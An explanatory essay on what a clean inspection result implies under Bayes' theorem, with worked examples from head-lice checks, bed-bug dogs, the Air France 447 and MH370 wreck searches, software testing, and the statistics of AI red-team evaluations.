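# What a clean inspection shows when its power to detect problems is unknown

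## How a clean result changes a probability

An inspection gives a clean result when it finds no problem. Examples are a mammogram that shows nothing abnormal, a software test that runs without a failure, and a sonar survey that shows no wreck on a stretch of sea floor. Companies that test AI models for dangerous behaviour also publish clean results. A clean result normally lowers the probability that the problem exists. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis after an observation, gives the size of the reduction. The reduction depends mainly on how likely the problem was before the inspection and how often the inspection finds such problems when they exist.

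### Two ways of checking for lice

A parent can check a child for head lice by parting the hair and examining the scalp, or by wet combing, which takes longer. In wet combing, the parent works conditioner into the hair to keep the lice still, draws a fine comb through it, and wipes the comb on paper to check for lice. Feldmeier (2010) reviewed studies of both methods in *Diagnosis of Head Lice Infestations*. Wet combing finds about 90% of active infestations, even in children who carry only a few lice. Visual inspection found 29% in a German study that compared the two methods.

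Before using these figures in a calculation, the parent has to decide what counts as the problem. An active infestation means living lice or eggs that can still hatch, and only that needs treatment. A child who had lice some months ago may carry only empty egg shells. Of 138 pupils in Turkey with eggs in their hair, only 7% had young or adult lice two weeks later. For past infestations, the ranking of the methods reverses, with visual inspection finding 86% of them and combing 68%. The question "Does she have lice?" therefore has no single detection rate, and a clean result means nothing definite until someone says which condition it is supposed to rule out. Here, the problem is an active infestation.

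The *prior*, p, is the probability that the child has an active infestation before anyone checks, and the *posterior* is that probability after the result is known. *Sensitivity*, s, is the probability that the inspection reports a problem when there is one, and it is 0.9 for wet combing. (Statisticians planning a study call the corresponding quantity its power.) *Specificity*, t, is the probability that the inspection reports nothing when there is no problem. For lice it ought to be close to 1, since an adult louse is visible to the naked eye, but people sometimes raise false alarms. Feldmeier cites an American reference centre that received 614 specimens from people who thought they had found lice. Only 59% contained lice or eggs, and 35% contained dandruff or similar debris.

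In this example, there are no false alarms, so t = 1, and 100 in every 1,000 children have lice, a prior of 10%. Combing finds 90 of the 100 and misses 10. The 900 children without lice all have clean results. Of the 910 clean results, 10 are wrong, so a child with a clean result has a 10 in 910 chance of having lice, or 1.1%.

The same steps work for any p and s. A clean result can come about because the problem is there and the inspection missed it, which has probability p(1 − s), or because there is no problem, which has probability 1 − p. The posterior is the share of the total that the misses make up:

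posterior = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)] = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

With the prior held at 10%, sensitivity makes a great deal of difference:

| Sensitivity | Clean results per 1,000 children | Of these, children with lice | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 910 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 950 | 50 | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90 | 9.1% |

Visual inspection has a sensitivity of 0.29, so a clean result lowers a 10% probability only to 7.3%. A parent who looks, sees nothing and stops worrying still faces about a one in fourteen chance that the problem is there.

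The chance that a child has lice after a clean combing depends on how likely lice were beforehand as well as on the combing's sensitivity. If the prior is 10%, a clean combing with 90% sensitivity leaves a 1.1% chance of lice. In a class where half the children have them, the same result leaves 9.1%, which is also what a nearly useless inspection leaves when the prior is 10%. A parent therefore can't work out the remaining chance from the sensitivity alone, for example by subtracting 90% from 100%.

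### False alarms and the odds form

When false alarms are possible, the calculation is easier in odds. The odds of a problem are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. A clean result has probability 1 − s if the problem is there and t if it is not, and Bayes' theorem becomes a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − s)/t

A clean result affects the probability of a problem only through the multiplier (1 − s)/t. The closer the multiplier is to zero, the more a clean result lowers that probability, and at 1 the probability stays the same.

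False alarms weaken a clean result because they make clean results less common where there is no problem. In *Accuracy of Trained Canines for Detecting Bed Bugs*, Cooper, Wang and Singh (2014) tested 11 dog-and-handler teams in occupied flats in New Jersey, using traps under the furniture, backed by visual searches, to establish which flats had bugs. All the handlers believed that their dogs found at least 95% of infestations. On average, the dogs found 44% and raised false alarms in 15% of the flats where the researchers found no live bugs. So s is 0.44, t is 0.85 and the multiplier is 0.56/0.85, or 0.66. A clean result therefore lowers a 10% prior to 6.8%, compared with 5.9% if the dogs had raised no false alarms.

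Some teams did far worse than the average. One alerted in 2 of 13 infested flats and 1 of 7 flats without bugs, which are about the same rate. These counts are tiny, but at face value they give a multiplier of 0.99, so a clean report from that team lowers a 10% probability of bugs only to 9.9%.

Overall accuracy can hide this. In a building of 102 flats, nine of them infested, another dog team found two of the infestations and raised seven false alarms. It was right about 86% of the flats, but Cooper and colleagues call that figure misleading because it comes almost entirely from the many flats without bugs. Before the inspection, 8.8% of the flats had bugs. Among the 93 flats where the dog did not alert, seven had bugs, or 7.5%.

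### Coverage

Seven of the 11 teams had not planned to search kitchens, bathrooms and every closet. Five added these areas when the researchers asked, but the other two refused because they were confident that no bugs would be there. Those two teams would miss an infestation confined to the kitchen, however good the dog's nose was.

Sensitivity is the product of two probabilities, s = c × d. *Coverage*, c, is the probability that the problem, if there is one, lies within what the inspector inspected. *Detectability*, d, is the probability that the inspector finds the problem if it lies there.

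If coverage is one half, even a perfect instrument (d = 1) has a sensitivity of 0.5, and a clean result cannot lower a 10% prior below 5.3%. With d = 0.9, the sensitivity is 0.45 and the posterior is 5.8%. Raising detectability from 0.9 to 1 would therefore lower the posterior by only half a percentage point. Inspecting the other half with the imperfect instrument would lower it to 1.1%.

Coverage is a probability, so floor area or number of rooms can be a poor guide to it. Lice prefer to glue their eggs to hair at the temples, behind the ears and on the neck. An inspector who checks only those places examines a small part of the head but, by Feldmeier's figures, finds 80 to 90% of past infestations. Conversely, an inspector can check nine tenths of a building but leave out the tenth where problems usually occur.

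### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

People often quote the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" against anyone who draws comfort from a clean result. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the wording to an 1895 dispute among geologists over how foreign boulders had reached England. One of them credited it to a colleague, Dugald Bell. Two years later Bell himself argued that the sea had never covered the land in question, because it would have left traces all over the country and hardly any had turned up. Carl Sagan used the saying about intelligent life on other planets, and Donald Rumsfeld, as US defence secretary, about the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq in 2002.

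Taken literally, the saying conflicts with the arithmetic above. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) sets out the conditions under which it is false, using the example of a man in a cabin who looks for bear tracks in the snow and finds none. The lack of tracks is evidence that no bear came if he is not already certain that one did, if tracks are more likely when a bear has come than when none has, and if he takes account of everything else he knows.

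The condition about tracks is that s exceeds the false-alarm rate, 1 − t. Equivalently, 1 − s is less than t, so an inspection is more likely to come up clean when there is no problem than when there is one. The multiplier is then below 1, so a clean result lowers the probability of a problem unless that probability was already 0 or 1.

Because people must use everything they know, they cannot rely on a sensitivity that does not apply to their case. Stephens imagines that the man shares the cabin with a friend who covers up any bear tracks he sees. Tracks are still a good sign of bears in general, but here the man would find none whether or not a bear had come. His sensitivity is zero, so he learns nothing from the clean snow.

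An experiment that could confirm a hypothesis must also be capable of disconfirming it, which Strevens (2008) calls the "risk principle" in *Objective Evidence and Absence*. This is because the prior has to equal the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by their chances. Otherwise, a person could predict which way the result would move their probability on average, and should have moved it already. Suppose the lice inspection has a sensitivity of 0.1, a prior of 10% and no false alarms. It has a 1% chance of finding lice, which would raise the probability by 90 points to certainty. It has a 99% chance of coming up clean, which must lower the probability by only 0.9 points to keep the average at 10%. A clean result from an inspection that seldom finds anything can therefore be nearly uninformative, even if finding something would be very informative.

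The philosopher of science Elliott Sober uses this point in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009) to defend the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. He grants that the saying is false as it stands, but reads it charitably to mean that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence. In his main example, a fossil intermediate in form between two species supports the view that they share an ancestor. Failing to find one counts against that view, but hardly at all, because so few animals fossilise and so few fossils are found. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, similarly hold that the standard textbook examples of fallacious arguments from a lack of evidence are weak rather than unsound.

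Strevens finds it odd to read a slogan as meaning nearly the opposite of its words, and offers another interpretation. Suppose the question is whether a particular intermediate animal ever lived. Finding its fossil proves that it did, whatever the odds of fossilisation were, because an animal that never lived leaves no fossil. Everybody can agree that failing to find a fossil counts against the animal's existence, but how much it counts depends on the chance of finding one if the animal did live, and scientists will estimate that chance differently. On Strevens's reading, the saying means that a fruitless search is not *objective* evidence. He admits that this doctrine is extreme, since it implies that no amount of failed searching, short of searching everywhere, would ever count scientifically against the existence of anything. The doctrine doesn't affect the lice and bed-bug calculations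 as long as everyone accepts the same s and t, because everyone then gets the same multiplier. It starts to matter when the sensitivity is itself uncertain.

Brewer objects that geologists are right to argue from absence even where the evidence was unlikely to survive. Blueschist, a rock that some geologists think forms only where one tectonic plate slides beneath another, is missing from the geological record before about a billion years ago. If geologists treat this gap as a sign that plate tectonics started late, anyone who disagrees has to explain what destroyed the older blueschist, and Brewer thinks such explanations are worth having. That is a good reason to pursue the hypothesis of a late start, but it does not make the hypothesis more probable than the multiplier allows.

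The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is correct about evidence that nobody gathered. One of the bed-bug dogs was so tired from the heat that it could not inspect the last flat on its list. No alert came from that flat or from the flats the dog had searched and passed, so a careless record would show them alike. The searched flats have negative evidence, which lowers their odds of having bugs. The last flat has missing evidence. The chance of no alert there was 1 whether or not it had bugs, so the multiplier is 1 and the probability of bugs stays the same. Strevens likewise excludes the expedition whose truck breaks down on the way to the fossil fields. If the dog passed a flat without searching its kitchen, the clean report includes missing evidence, which the coverage term in the formula allows for.

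Eva and Hartmann point out that standard Bayesian theory has no canonical procedure for updating on the mere lack of relevant evidence, although people reason from it constantly, as when someone leaves a fan on overnight because they know of no good reason to think it dangerous. Whether that is sensible depends on how likely they were to have heard of such a reason by now if one existed. Silence from a laboratory that telephones only with bad news is informative because it serves as a clean result, with its own sensitivity.

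The saying is best read as "absence of evidence is not proof of absence", a version that Cook (2011) observes would be true. Stephens allows that Sagan and Rumsfeld may have meant something like this. Under the formula, unless the problem was impossible from the start, the posterior reaches zero only when s = 1, meaning the inspection covers everything and misses nothing. At any lower sensitivity, some probability remains, however small. Cook gives the example of the dodo, which nobody has seen for three centuries and which is almost certainly extinct. His other example is the coelacanth, a fish that scientists knew only from fossils and believed had died out 65 million years ago, until a fisherman caught one in 1938.

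## The search for Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with 228 people on board. Over the following year, three searches for the wreck on the sea floor failed. A fourth search found it in April 2011 near the centre of the original search area, where a ship had already listened for it in the first month.

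The Air France searchers knew that a wreck existed and wanted to know where it was, whereas a parent who combs for lice wants to know whether there are any. In a search like theirs, the prior is a map that gives each patch of sea floor a probability of containing the wreck. A clean search of one patch lowers the probability there and raises the probability of the unsearched patches, because the total must stay at 1. Analysts used this method, called Bayesian search theory, to look for the American submarine *Scorpion* in 1968, and the US Coast Guard now plans searches for missing boats and people with a program based on it.

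### The map before any search

In July 2010, after the three failed searches, the French air accident investigation agency (BEA) asked analysts from Metron, an American consultancy, to work out where the wreck was most likely to be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how they did it.

The aircraft reported its position by satellite every ten minutes, and its last report was at 02:10:34. Its last maintenance message arrived at 02:14:26. From this the BEA calculated that the aircraft had come down within 40 nautical miles (74 km) of its last known position. Stone and colleagues assigned a probability of 1 to the aircraft being within that circle, which covers more than 17,000 square kilometres.

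They then combined three ideas about where in the circle the wreck lay. The first, weighted 0.35, was that it was equally likely to be anywhere. The second, also weighted 0.35, favoured the centre of the circle. It was based on nine earlier accidents in which pilots lost control at cruising altitude, and all nine aircraft had hit the ground or sea within 20 nautical miles of where the trouble began. The third was a drift calculation, which traced recovered bodies backwards through the estimated winds and currents to a possible crash site. It got the lowest weight, 0.30, because nobody knew the currents well.

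The analysts chose the weights by judgement, in discussion with the BEA. A computer then drew 75,000 random points from the combined map, each a possible location of the wreck. When a search found nothing, the analysts reduced each point's weight in proportion to how likely the search was to have found a wreck there.

### How a clean search moves the probability

A map with four cells can illustrate the calculation. Before any search, the wreck has a 40% probability of being in cell A, 30% in B, 20% in C and 10% in D. Searchers tow underwater microphones (hydrophones) with a detectability of 0.77 through A and B and hear nothing. Later they scan B and C using sonar with a detectability of 0.9 and see nothing.

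Updating the map means multiplying each cell's probability by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then dividing by the total. The hydrophones miss a wreck in A or B with probability 0.23, so A goes from 0.40 to 0.092 and B from 0.30 to 0.069. C and D stay at 0.20 and 0.10 because a search elsewhere was certain to miss a wreck in either of them. Dividing the four numbers by their sum, 0.461, gives the second column of the table. The same calculation for the sonar search gives the third column.

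| Cell | Before any search | After hydrophones in A and B | After sonar in B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 42% |
| B | 30% | 15% | 3% |
| C | 20% | 43% | 9% |
| D | 10% | 22% | 46% |

The probability that the wreck is in cell A falls to 20% and then rises to 42%, although nobody has searched A again. The sonar search has made B and C very unlikely, so the probabilities of A and D rise to keep the total at 100%.

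The total of 0.461 is the probability that the hydrophone search would come up clean, so the search's sensitivity is 0.539. This equals the coverage of 0.7 (the prior probability in A and B) multiplied by the detectability of 0.77.

### Four clean searches

Stone and colleagues had to account for four searches that had found nothing. In one of them, aircraft and ships looked for floating debris for almost six days. The analysts used Coast Guard tables to estimate how likely the crews were to spot an object the size of a four-man raft, which is about the size of the aircraft galley that was eventually found. By these estimates, it was surprising that the crews had found nothing for so long. The analysts therefore allowed a probability of 0.7 that the search had been ineffective for reasons unknown to them. If a working search would have missed debris from some location with probability 0.1,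 they set the probability of a miss at 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.73. As a result, the failed search could only slightly change their map of where the wreck was likely to be.

The underwater search began on 10 June 2009. Each of the aircraft's two flight recorders carried an underwater acoustic beacon with a battery expected to last about 40 days. Two tugs towed US Navy hydrophones deep below the surface to listen for the beacons, and a French nuclear submarine listened elsewhere. According to BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012), the teams covered about 22,000 square kilometres in 31 days, roughly 76% of the planned search area, and detected neither beacon.

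Once the batteries had run down, searchers had to look for the wreckage itself. In August 2009 a French research ship scanned 1,230 square kilometres with sonar, in a strip to the south that the hydrophones had not reached. In April and May 2010, two ships with towed sonar and underwater robots covered nearly 6,300 more. Stone and colleagues gave these sonar searches a detectability of 0.9, which they considered conservative because the sonar had picked out objects as small as oil drums.

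The 2010 teams started in a rectangle north and west of the last known position. Oceanographers had worked backwards from the drifting bodies and debris and concluded that this rectangle contained the wreck with 95% probability. Their estimate depended on currents that hardly anyone had measured. The BEA reports that the first drift models, run in 2009, disagreed by around 100 km after five days. When Metron repeated the drift calculation with random errors in the winds and currents, the possible crash sites spread far beyond the 40-mile circle. Stone, the lead analyst, adds in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) that the rectangle fell in a very unlikely part of that spread.

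The 2010 teams also lost time to a false alarm. The French navy reanalysed the submarine's recordings and reported what seemed to be beacon signals to the south-west. A ship left its planned area to search the new one from 7 to 12 May. The wreck was later found 40 nautical miles away.

*Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2011) calculates the combined sensitivity of the underwater searches. By its map, the searchers had a 41% chance of finding the wreck by the end of the hydrophone search, 45% by the end of August 2009 and 58% by the end of May 2010. Even on fairly generous assumptions about the equipment, there was a 42% chance that all three attempts would fail.

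### The beacons

After the hydrophone search for the underwater locator beacons (ULBs), the BEA graded each square of the search area by how reliably the equipment had covered it, "assuming that the ULBs would work". On that assumption, the area around the last known position looked well searched, and the next sonar search covered an area where nobody had listened for the beacons.

Stone and colleagues gave each beacon a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash. They estimated that a hydrophone passing within 1,730 metres to the side of a working beacon would detect it with probability 0.9. The physics suggested a probability at least that high, but they capped every sensor at 0.9 because estimates from manufacturers and operators had tended to be too optimistic in past searches.

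How much the second beacon helps depends on whether the two fail independently. If they do, both survive with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and exactly one survives with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. A hydrophone misses two working beacons with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The probability of detecting at least one is then

0.64 × 0.99 + 0.32 × 0.9 = 0.92

But the two beacons went through the same crash. If they were mounted close together, whatever destroyed one would probably have destroyed the other. In the extreme case they always survive or fail together, so the second is no help, and the probability of detection is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The analysts gave this case a weight of 0.75 and independence 0.25, which yields 0.77.

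If the beacons fail together, the chance of detection falls from 0.92 to 0.72, and the chance of a miss rises from 0.08 to 0.28. The weight that a clean search leaves on a searched location depends on the chance of a miss, so it is about three and a half times as large.

Repeating a search also helps less when the beacons may be dead. On 22 and 23 June 2009, a hydrophone passed about 2,350 and then 2,000 metres from the beacon that underwater robots later recovered. The BEA calculates that an operator could in theory have heard a signal for about half an hour on each day. As Stone and colleagues describe their method, each pass within range multiplies the chance of a miss by 0.23, so two passes would reduce it to 0.05. This assumes that the passes fail independently, but both would miss a dead beacon. The weights above imply a 0.16 probability that both beacons were dead, and no number of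 passes can bring the chance of a miss below that. With two passes it is about 0.17, more than three times the figure that assumes independence.

Stone and colleagues had doubts about the beacons beyond these figures, so they drew an alternative map assuming both had failed. It left out the hydrophone search, which could not have found anything if the beacons were silent. The combined sensitivity of the underwater searches dropped from 58% to 29%, and the centre of the circle became the most promising place to look.

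The four-cell map changes in a similar way. The table gives each cell's probability after both clean searches, under three assumptions about the beacons. If both beacons certainly work, the hydrophones have a detectability of 0.99.

| Cell | Both beacons work | Survival uncertain (0.77) | Both beacons failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 42% | 73% |
| B | under 1% | 3% | 5% |
| C | 16% | 9% | 4% |
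| D | 80% | 46% | 18% |

Anyone who assumes the beacons worked will put nearly all further effort into D. If the beacons' survival is treated as uncertain, A is also a sensible place to start, because a sonar search there has a 38% chance of success, compared with 41% for D. If the beacons failed, the chances are 65% for A and 16% for D. Starting in A is therefore only 3 percentage points less likely to succeed when the beacons' survival is uncertain, and 49 points more likely if they failed.

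The BEA chose a similar course in 2011. It sent three underwater robots with sonar to work outwards from the centre of the circle, skipping areas that earlier teams had scanned with sonar. They began on 25 March. On 2 April, data from the eighteenth dive showed a cluster of objects about 600 metres long, and photographs the next day confirmed it was the aircraft. It lay 3,900 metres down, about 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position.

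### How much the analysts could have known

The figure of 0.8 for beacon survival was partly a judgement. Stone and colleagues say they based it on survival data from earlier crashes. But *In Search of Air France Flight 447* (Stone, 2011), an earlier account, says that those data made it look very unlikely that both beacons had failed, and that the team settled on 0.8 "in spite of this evidence" after consulting the BEA. If the team had used the crash data unadjusted, the hydrophone search would have counted more heavily against the area where the wreck lay.

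Using two maps was also awkward because neither showed how likely it was that the beacons had failed. Stone later agreed that a single calculation covering both the location and the state of the beacons would have been better, since it would have updated the probability of beacon failure along with the map. Metron's published figures allow a rough version of that calculation. The three underwater searches had a 42% chance of finding nothing overall, and a 71% chance if both beacons were dead. Finding nothing in all three therefore raises the probability of a double failure from 16% to about 27%. If the wreck were already known to lie under a single hydrophone track, hearing nothing would raise it to about 70%, since dead beacons account for 0.16 of the 0.23 chance of a miss.

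It is uncertain whether the beacons failed in the crash. Searchers found only one of the two, the beacon from the cockpit voice recorder. Stone and colleagues report that it gave no signal even with a charged battery, and infer that the crash had disabled both beacons. The BEA reports an abnormal signal with a new battery and calls the test inconclusive, because the beacon had spent nearly two years on the sea floor. Nobody can check the hydrophone data for a faint signal either, because the towed equipment did not record the raw sound. A fault in the hydrophones could also have made both passes worthless, as failed beacons would have.

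Stone and colleagues credit the Bayesian method with the discovery and argue that failing to use it in 2010 delayed the find by up to a year. The statistician Alan Welsh is more cautious. His *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) suggests that the information and beliefs behind each search may have mattered more than the technique. If the analysts had believed that the hydrophones had ruled out the centre and had built that into the map, the same method would have sent the robots somewhere else. The table above supports his point, since all three columns use the same update rule and only the assumption about the beacons moves cell A from 3% to 73%.

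### Flight MH370

Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370 vanished on 8 March 2014 while flying from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people on board. Pieces of it washed ashore in the western Indian Ocean in 2015 and 2016 (Bickerton, 2026, *Map Shows Latest MH370 Search as Operation Resumes*). Searches of a large area of the southern Indian Ocean floor between 2014 and 2018 did not find the main wreckage.

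The Air France analysts could treat the edge of their circle as a firm boundary, so a clean search of one part could only move probability to other parts of the circle. The MH370 searchers had no comparable position report from shortly before the crash, so their map needs an extra cell for everywhere outside the planned search area. A clean search moves probability into that cell.

Suppose, for illustration, that a planned search area has an 80% chance of containing a wreck, and that sonar scans all of it with a 90% chance of detecting the wreck if it is there. After a clean result, the chance that the wreck is in the area falls to 29% and the chance that it is outside rises from 20% to 71%, so the sensible next step is to search somewhere new.

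This reasoning depends on the sonar having worked. If there was a 20% chance that a single fault made it useless throughout the area, the chance of missing a wreck there is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, and the probability that the wreck is in the area despite the clean search is 53%. Searchers would then have reason to search the area again with different equipment. The failure that misled the Air France searchers could not affect a sonar search for MH370, because sonar does not need a working beacon on the wreck. Searchers could still miss a wreck because of steep terrain or a mistake in reading the images.

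The search for MH370 resumed on 6 December 2026 and will run intermittently for a total of 60 days, according to *Malaysia confirms resumption of search for MH370 wreckage* (Xinhua, 2026). The marine robotics company Ocean Infinity has 7,428.54 square kilometres left to search under an agreement that expires on 30 June 2027. According to *Ocean Infinity's search for MH370 due to resume on December 6* (Gartland, 2026), the company's ship had already searched earlier in the year. Malaysia pays only if the company finds the wreck.

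Malaysia's transport ministry describes the designated area as the one with the highest probability of containing the aircraft. When a map covers a wide stretch of ocean, even the most probable area may have a low probability. If the remaining area has a 60% chance of containing the wreck, a clean sonar search with a detectability of 0.9 would lower that to 13%, and most of the probability would move elsewhere. If it has a 15% chance, the same result would lower that to 1.7%, but the rest of the map would hardly change because 85% of the probability was already outside the area.

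## Failure-free software tests and inspections of unknown sensitivity

The analysts who looked for Air France Flight 447 could estimate how often a hydrophone would miss a working beacon, but software testers seldom have a similar estimate for their tests. If a program passes ten tests, how much that lowers the probability of a fault depends on how likely each test was to expose one.

A test exposes a fault only if its input makes the faulty code do something wrong and a person or another program then detects the error. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, call the probability that both happen, given that the program is faulty, the program's *testability*. This is the sensitivity s of a single test. A person can examine the results of a few tests, but another program has to check the results of a million, and it can miss errors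 because it usually checks only some of the conditions that a correct output must meet.

A fault-free program passes every test, as long as the checker raises no false alarms. A faulty one passes n independent tests with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. With p as the prior probability of a fault, the posterior after n clean tests is

posterior = p(1 − s)ⁿ / [p(1 − s)ⁿ + 1 − p]

This is the formula for a clean lice inspection with (1 − s)ⁿ in place of 1 − s. To use it, the tester needs a value for s.

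### Averaging over an unknown sensitivity

For a single inspection, only the mean of the sensitivity s matters. If a tester thinks s is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, a fault escapes one test with probability 0.1 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, which averages to 0.5. The escape probability would also be 0.5 if s were known to be 0.5, so either way one clean test lowers a 10% prior probability of a fault to 5.3%.

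With two tests, the spread of s also matters. If s is 0.5, a fault escapes both tests with probability 0.25, and the posterior is 2.7%. If s is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, the probability is the average of 0.01 and 0.81, or 0.41, and the posterior is 4.4%. The posterior is higher because the two tests share one sensitivity. If a fault has escaped the first test, the low value of s is nine times as likely as the high one, so the second test will probably miss the fault as well.

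When the sensitivity s is uncertain, the chance of n clean results given a problem is the mean of (1 − s)ⁿ. This is never less than (1 − mean s)ⁿ, because the graph of (1 − s)ⁿ against s curves upwards, and the average height of such a curve is at least its height at the average point. Someone who puts their best guess of s into (1 − s)ⁿ will therefore be too reassured by a run of clean results.

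The table shows how much this matters for a 10% prior. The mean of s is 0.5 in every column. In the first column, s is 0.5. In the second, s is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the third, one problem in five is of a kind the inspection cannot find, and s is 0.625 for the rest.

| Clean results | s = 0.5 | s uniform from 0 to 1 | One in five undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
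| 2 | 2.7% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 0.011% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.11% | 2.2% |

If s is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that n tests all miss a fault, (1 − s)ⁿ, averages 1/(n + 1). Ten tests then all miss a fault with probability 1/11, compared with 1/1,024 when s is known to be 0.5, so the posterior probability of a fault is about 90 times as large. It still falls towards zero as more tests pass, but slowly.

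In the third column, the posterior stops falling. The *undetectable share*, q, is the probability that a problem, if there is one, is of a kind this inspection cannot find. However many times the inspection comes up clean, the posterior cannot fall below pq/(pq + 1 − p), which is about 2.2% for p = 0.1 and q = 0.2. The possibility of dead beacons sets a similar limit on the hydrophone search. In software, the undetectable share might consist of faults that appear only on dates the testers never tried, or errors in a part of the output that the checker ignores.

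Using different methods can help when repeating the same one doesn't. If a tester uses ten methods, and the sensitivity of each is a separate unknown with a mean of 0.5, all ten miss a fault with probability 1/1,024, and the posterior is again 0.011%. This holds only if the methods share no blind spot.

### Why a clean record does not reveal the sensitivity

A tester cannot learn s from failure-free results alone, because a faulty program produces the same record as a sound one when the test cannot detect the fault. Bertolino and Strigini describe the tester's difficulty as deciding whether a long run of successes means that faults are absent or that the testing is ineffective.

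In the uniform case, ten clean results lower the mean of s only from 0.5 to 0.496. The tester is by then 99% sure that the program has no fault, and a fault-free program would give clean results at any sensitivity. Only someone who was certain from the start that the program was faulty could learn much about s, since for them the same results would lower its mean to 0.083. Bertolino and Strigini remark that nobody can measure testability with certainty until the faults have been found, when it is no longer of interest.

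Sometimes a tester can give a range for s. If s lies between 0.1 and 0.9, ten clean results put the posterior between 1 in 90 billion and 3.7%. Anyone who needs reassurance can rely only on the upper figure, which comes from the lower bound on s. If that bound is zero, the upper figure stays at the prior of 10% no matter how many tests the program passes.

In the 1990s the software researcher Jeffrey Voas and colleagues proposed to work from a lower bound, h, on the probability that a faulty program fails a test. A faulty program would then pass n tests with probability at most (1 − h)ⁿ. If that came to 5%, they would report 95% confidence that a program that passed all n tests was correct. Bertolino and Strigini object that this confidence is not the probability that the program is correct. In their example, 200 of 10,000 programs are correct. All 200 pass, and so do about 490 of the 9,800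 faulty ones, so the probability that a program that passes is correct is 200/690, or 29%.

The lower bound is also hard to establish. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that it implies that faults which rarely cause failures are impossible, and an experiment can hardly show that rare faults nobody has observed are impossible.

### Planted cases

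To measure sensitivity, a tester needs programs known to be faulty. One way to get them is to plant faults, and the tester can then count how many the tests find. If every value of the sensitivity s from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, and the tests find k of m planted faults, the mean of s becomes (k + 1)/(m + 2). If they find 18 of 20, the mean is 0.86, and a clean result from one further inspection lowers a 10% prior probability of a fault to 1.5%. Without the planted-fault results, the same clean result would lower it only to 5.3%.

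If the tests find every planted fault, the observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. With a true miss rate of r, the chance of missing none of m independent planted faults is (1 − r)ᵐ. This equals 5% when r is about 3/m, so if the tests miss none, the miss rate is at most 3/m with 95% confidence (the *rule of three*). Finding 20 out of 20 faults gives an upper limit of 15%, and lowering that limit to 1% requires finding 300 out of 300.

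Testers can assess a series of tests more safely by measuring its sensitivity as a whole. The tester puts each planted fault through all ten tests and counts a miss only if the fault escapes every one. The series is then a single inspection, so only its mean sensitivity matters, and the tester does not have to assume that the tests miss faults independently. If none of 300 planted faults escapes, the tester can be 95% confident that the series misses at most 1% of faults, and therefore that a clean run on the real program lowers a 10% prior probability of a fault to 0.11% or less. With only 20 planted faults, the upper limit on that probability is 1.6%, at the same confidence.

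They also depend on the planted faults resembling real ones. Bertolino and Strigini doubt that planted faults do so in complex software, where many failures come from subtle mismatches between parts.

The rule of three also applies directly to runs of the system under test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses it for tests in which people try to get harmful answers out of a language model. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, its rate of harmful answers is at most 0.57%, or one in 174, with 95% confidence. For 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest test collection the paper reviews, the limit is one in 701. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT, a public set of 313 prompts. To reduce that chance below 5%, testers would need more than 2,995 prompts. These limits hold only for prompts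 like those in the test, and only if the checker recognises harmful answers.

### Failure-free operation and ultra-high reliability

If the tests imitate normal use and the checker catches every failure, a faulty program fails as often in use as in testing. The sensitivity of one test then equals the program's failure rate. Users would almost never encounter a fault that the tests would almost never find, so a faulty program can still be safe enough. Safety depends on the probability of a future failure, and a long period of failure-free operation is evidence about that probability.

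For some systems that evidence would have to be enormous. Aviation authorities require fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour in civil airliners. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered this requirement reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. They asked whether anyone could show that a program meets the requirement.

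They first considered an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the program will survive another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, this is one half, so after 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer gives the program an even chance of surviving another 1,000. To give it an even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours, the observer would first have to see it run without a failure for 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years.

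Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but only if it already supplies most of the confidence required. In a simple version of their model, an observer who gives the program an even chance of surviving b hours before the test will, after t₀ hours without failure, give it an even chance of surviving b + t₀ hours. To reach an even chance of surviving a million hours after a thousand-hour test, the observer must start by giving the program that chance of surviving 999,000 hours.

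NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) reach the same conclusion without priors in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The average wait for the first failure in testing would be more than a million years with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

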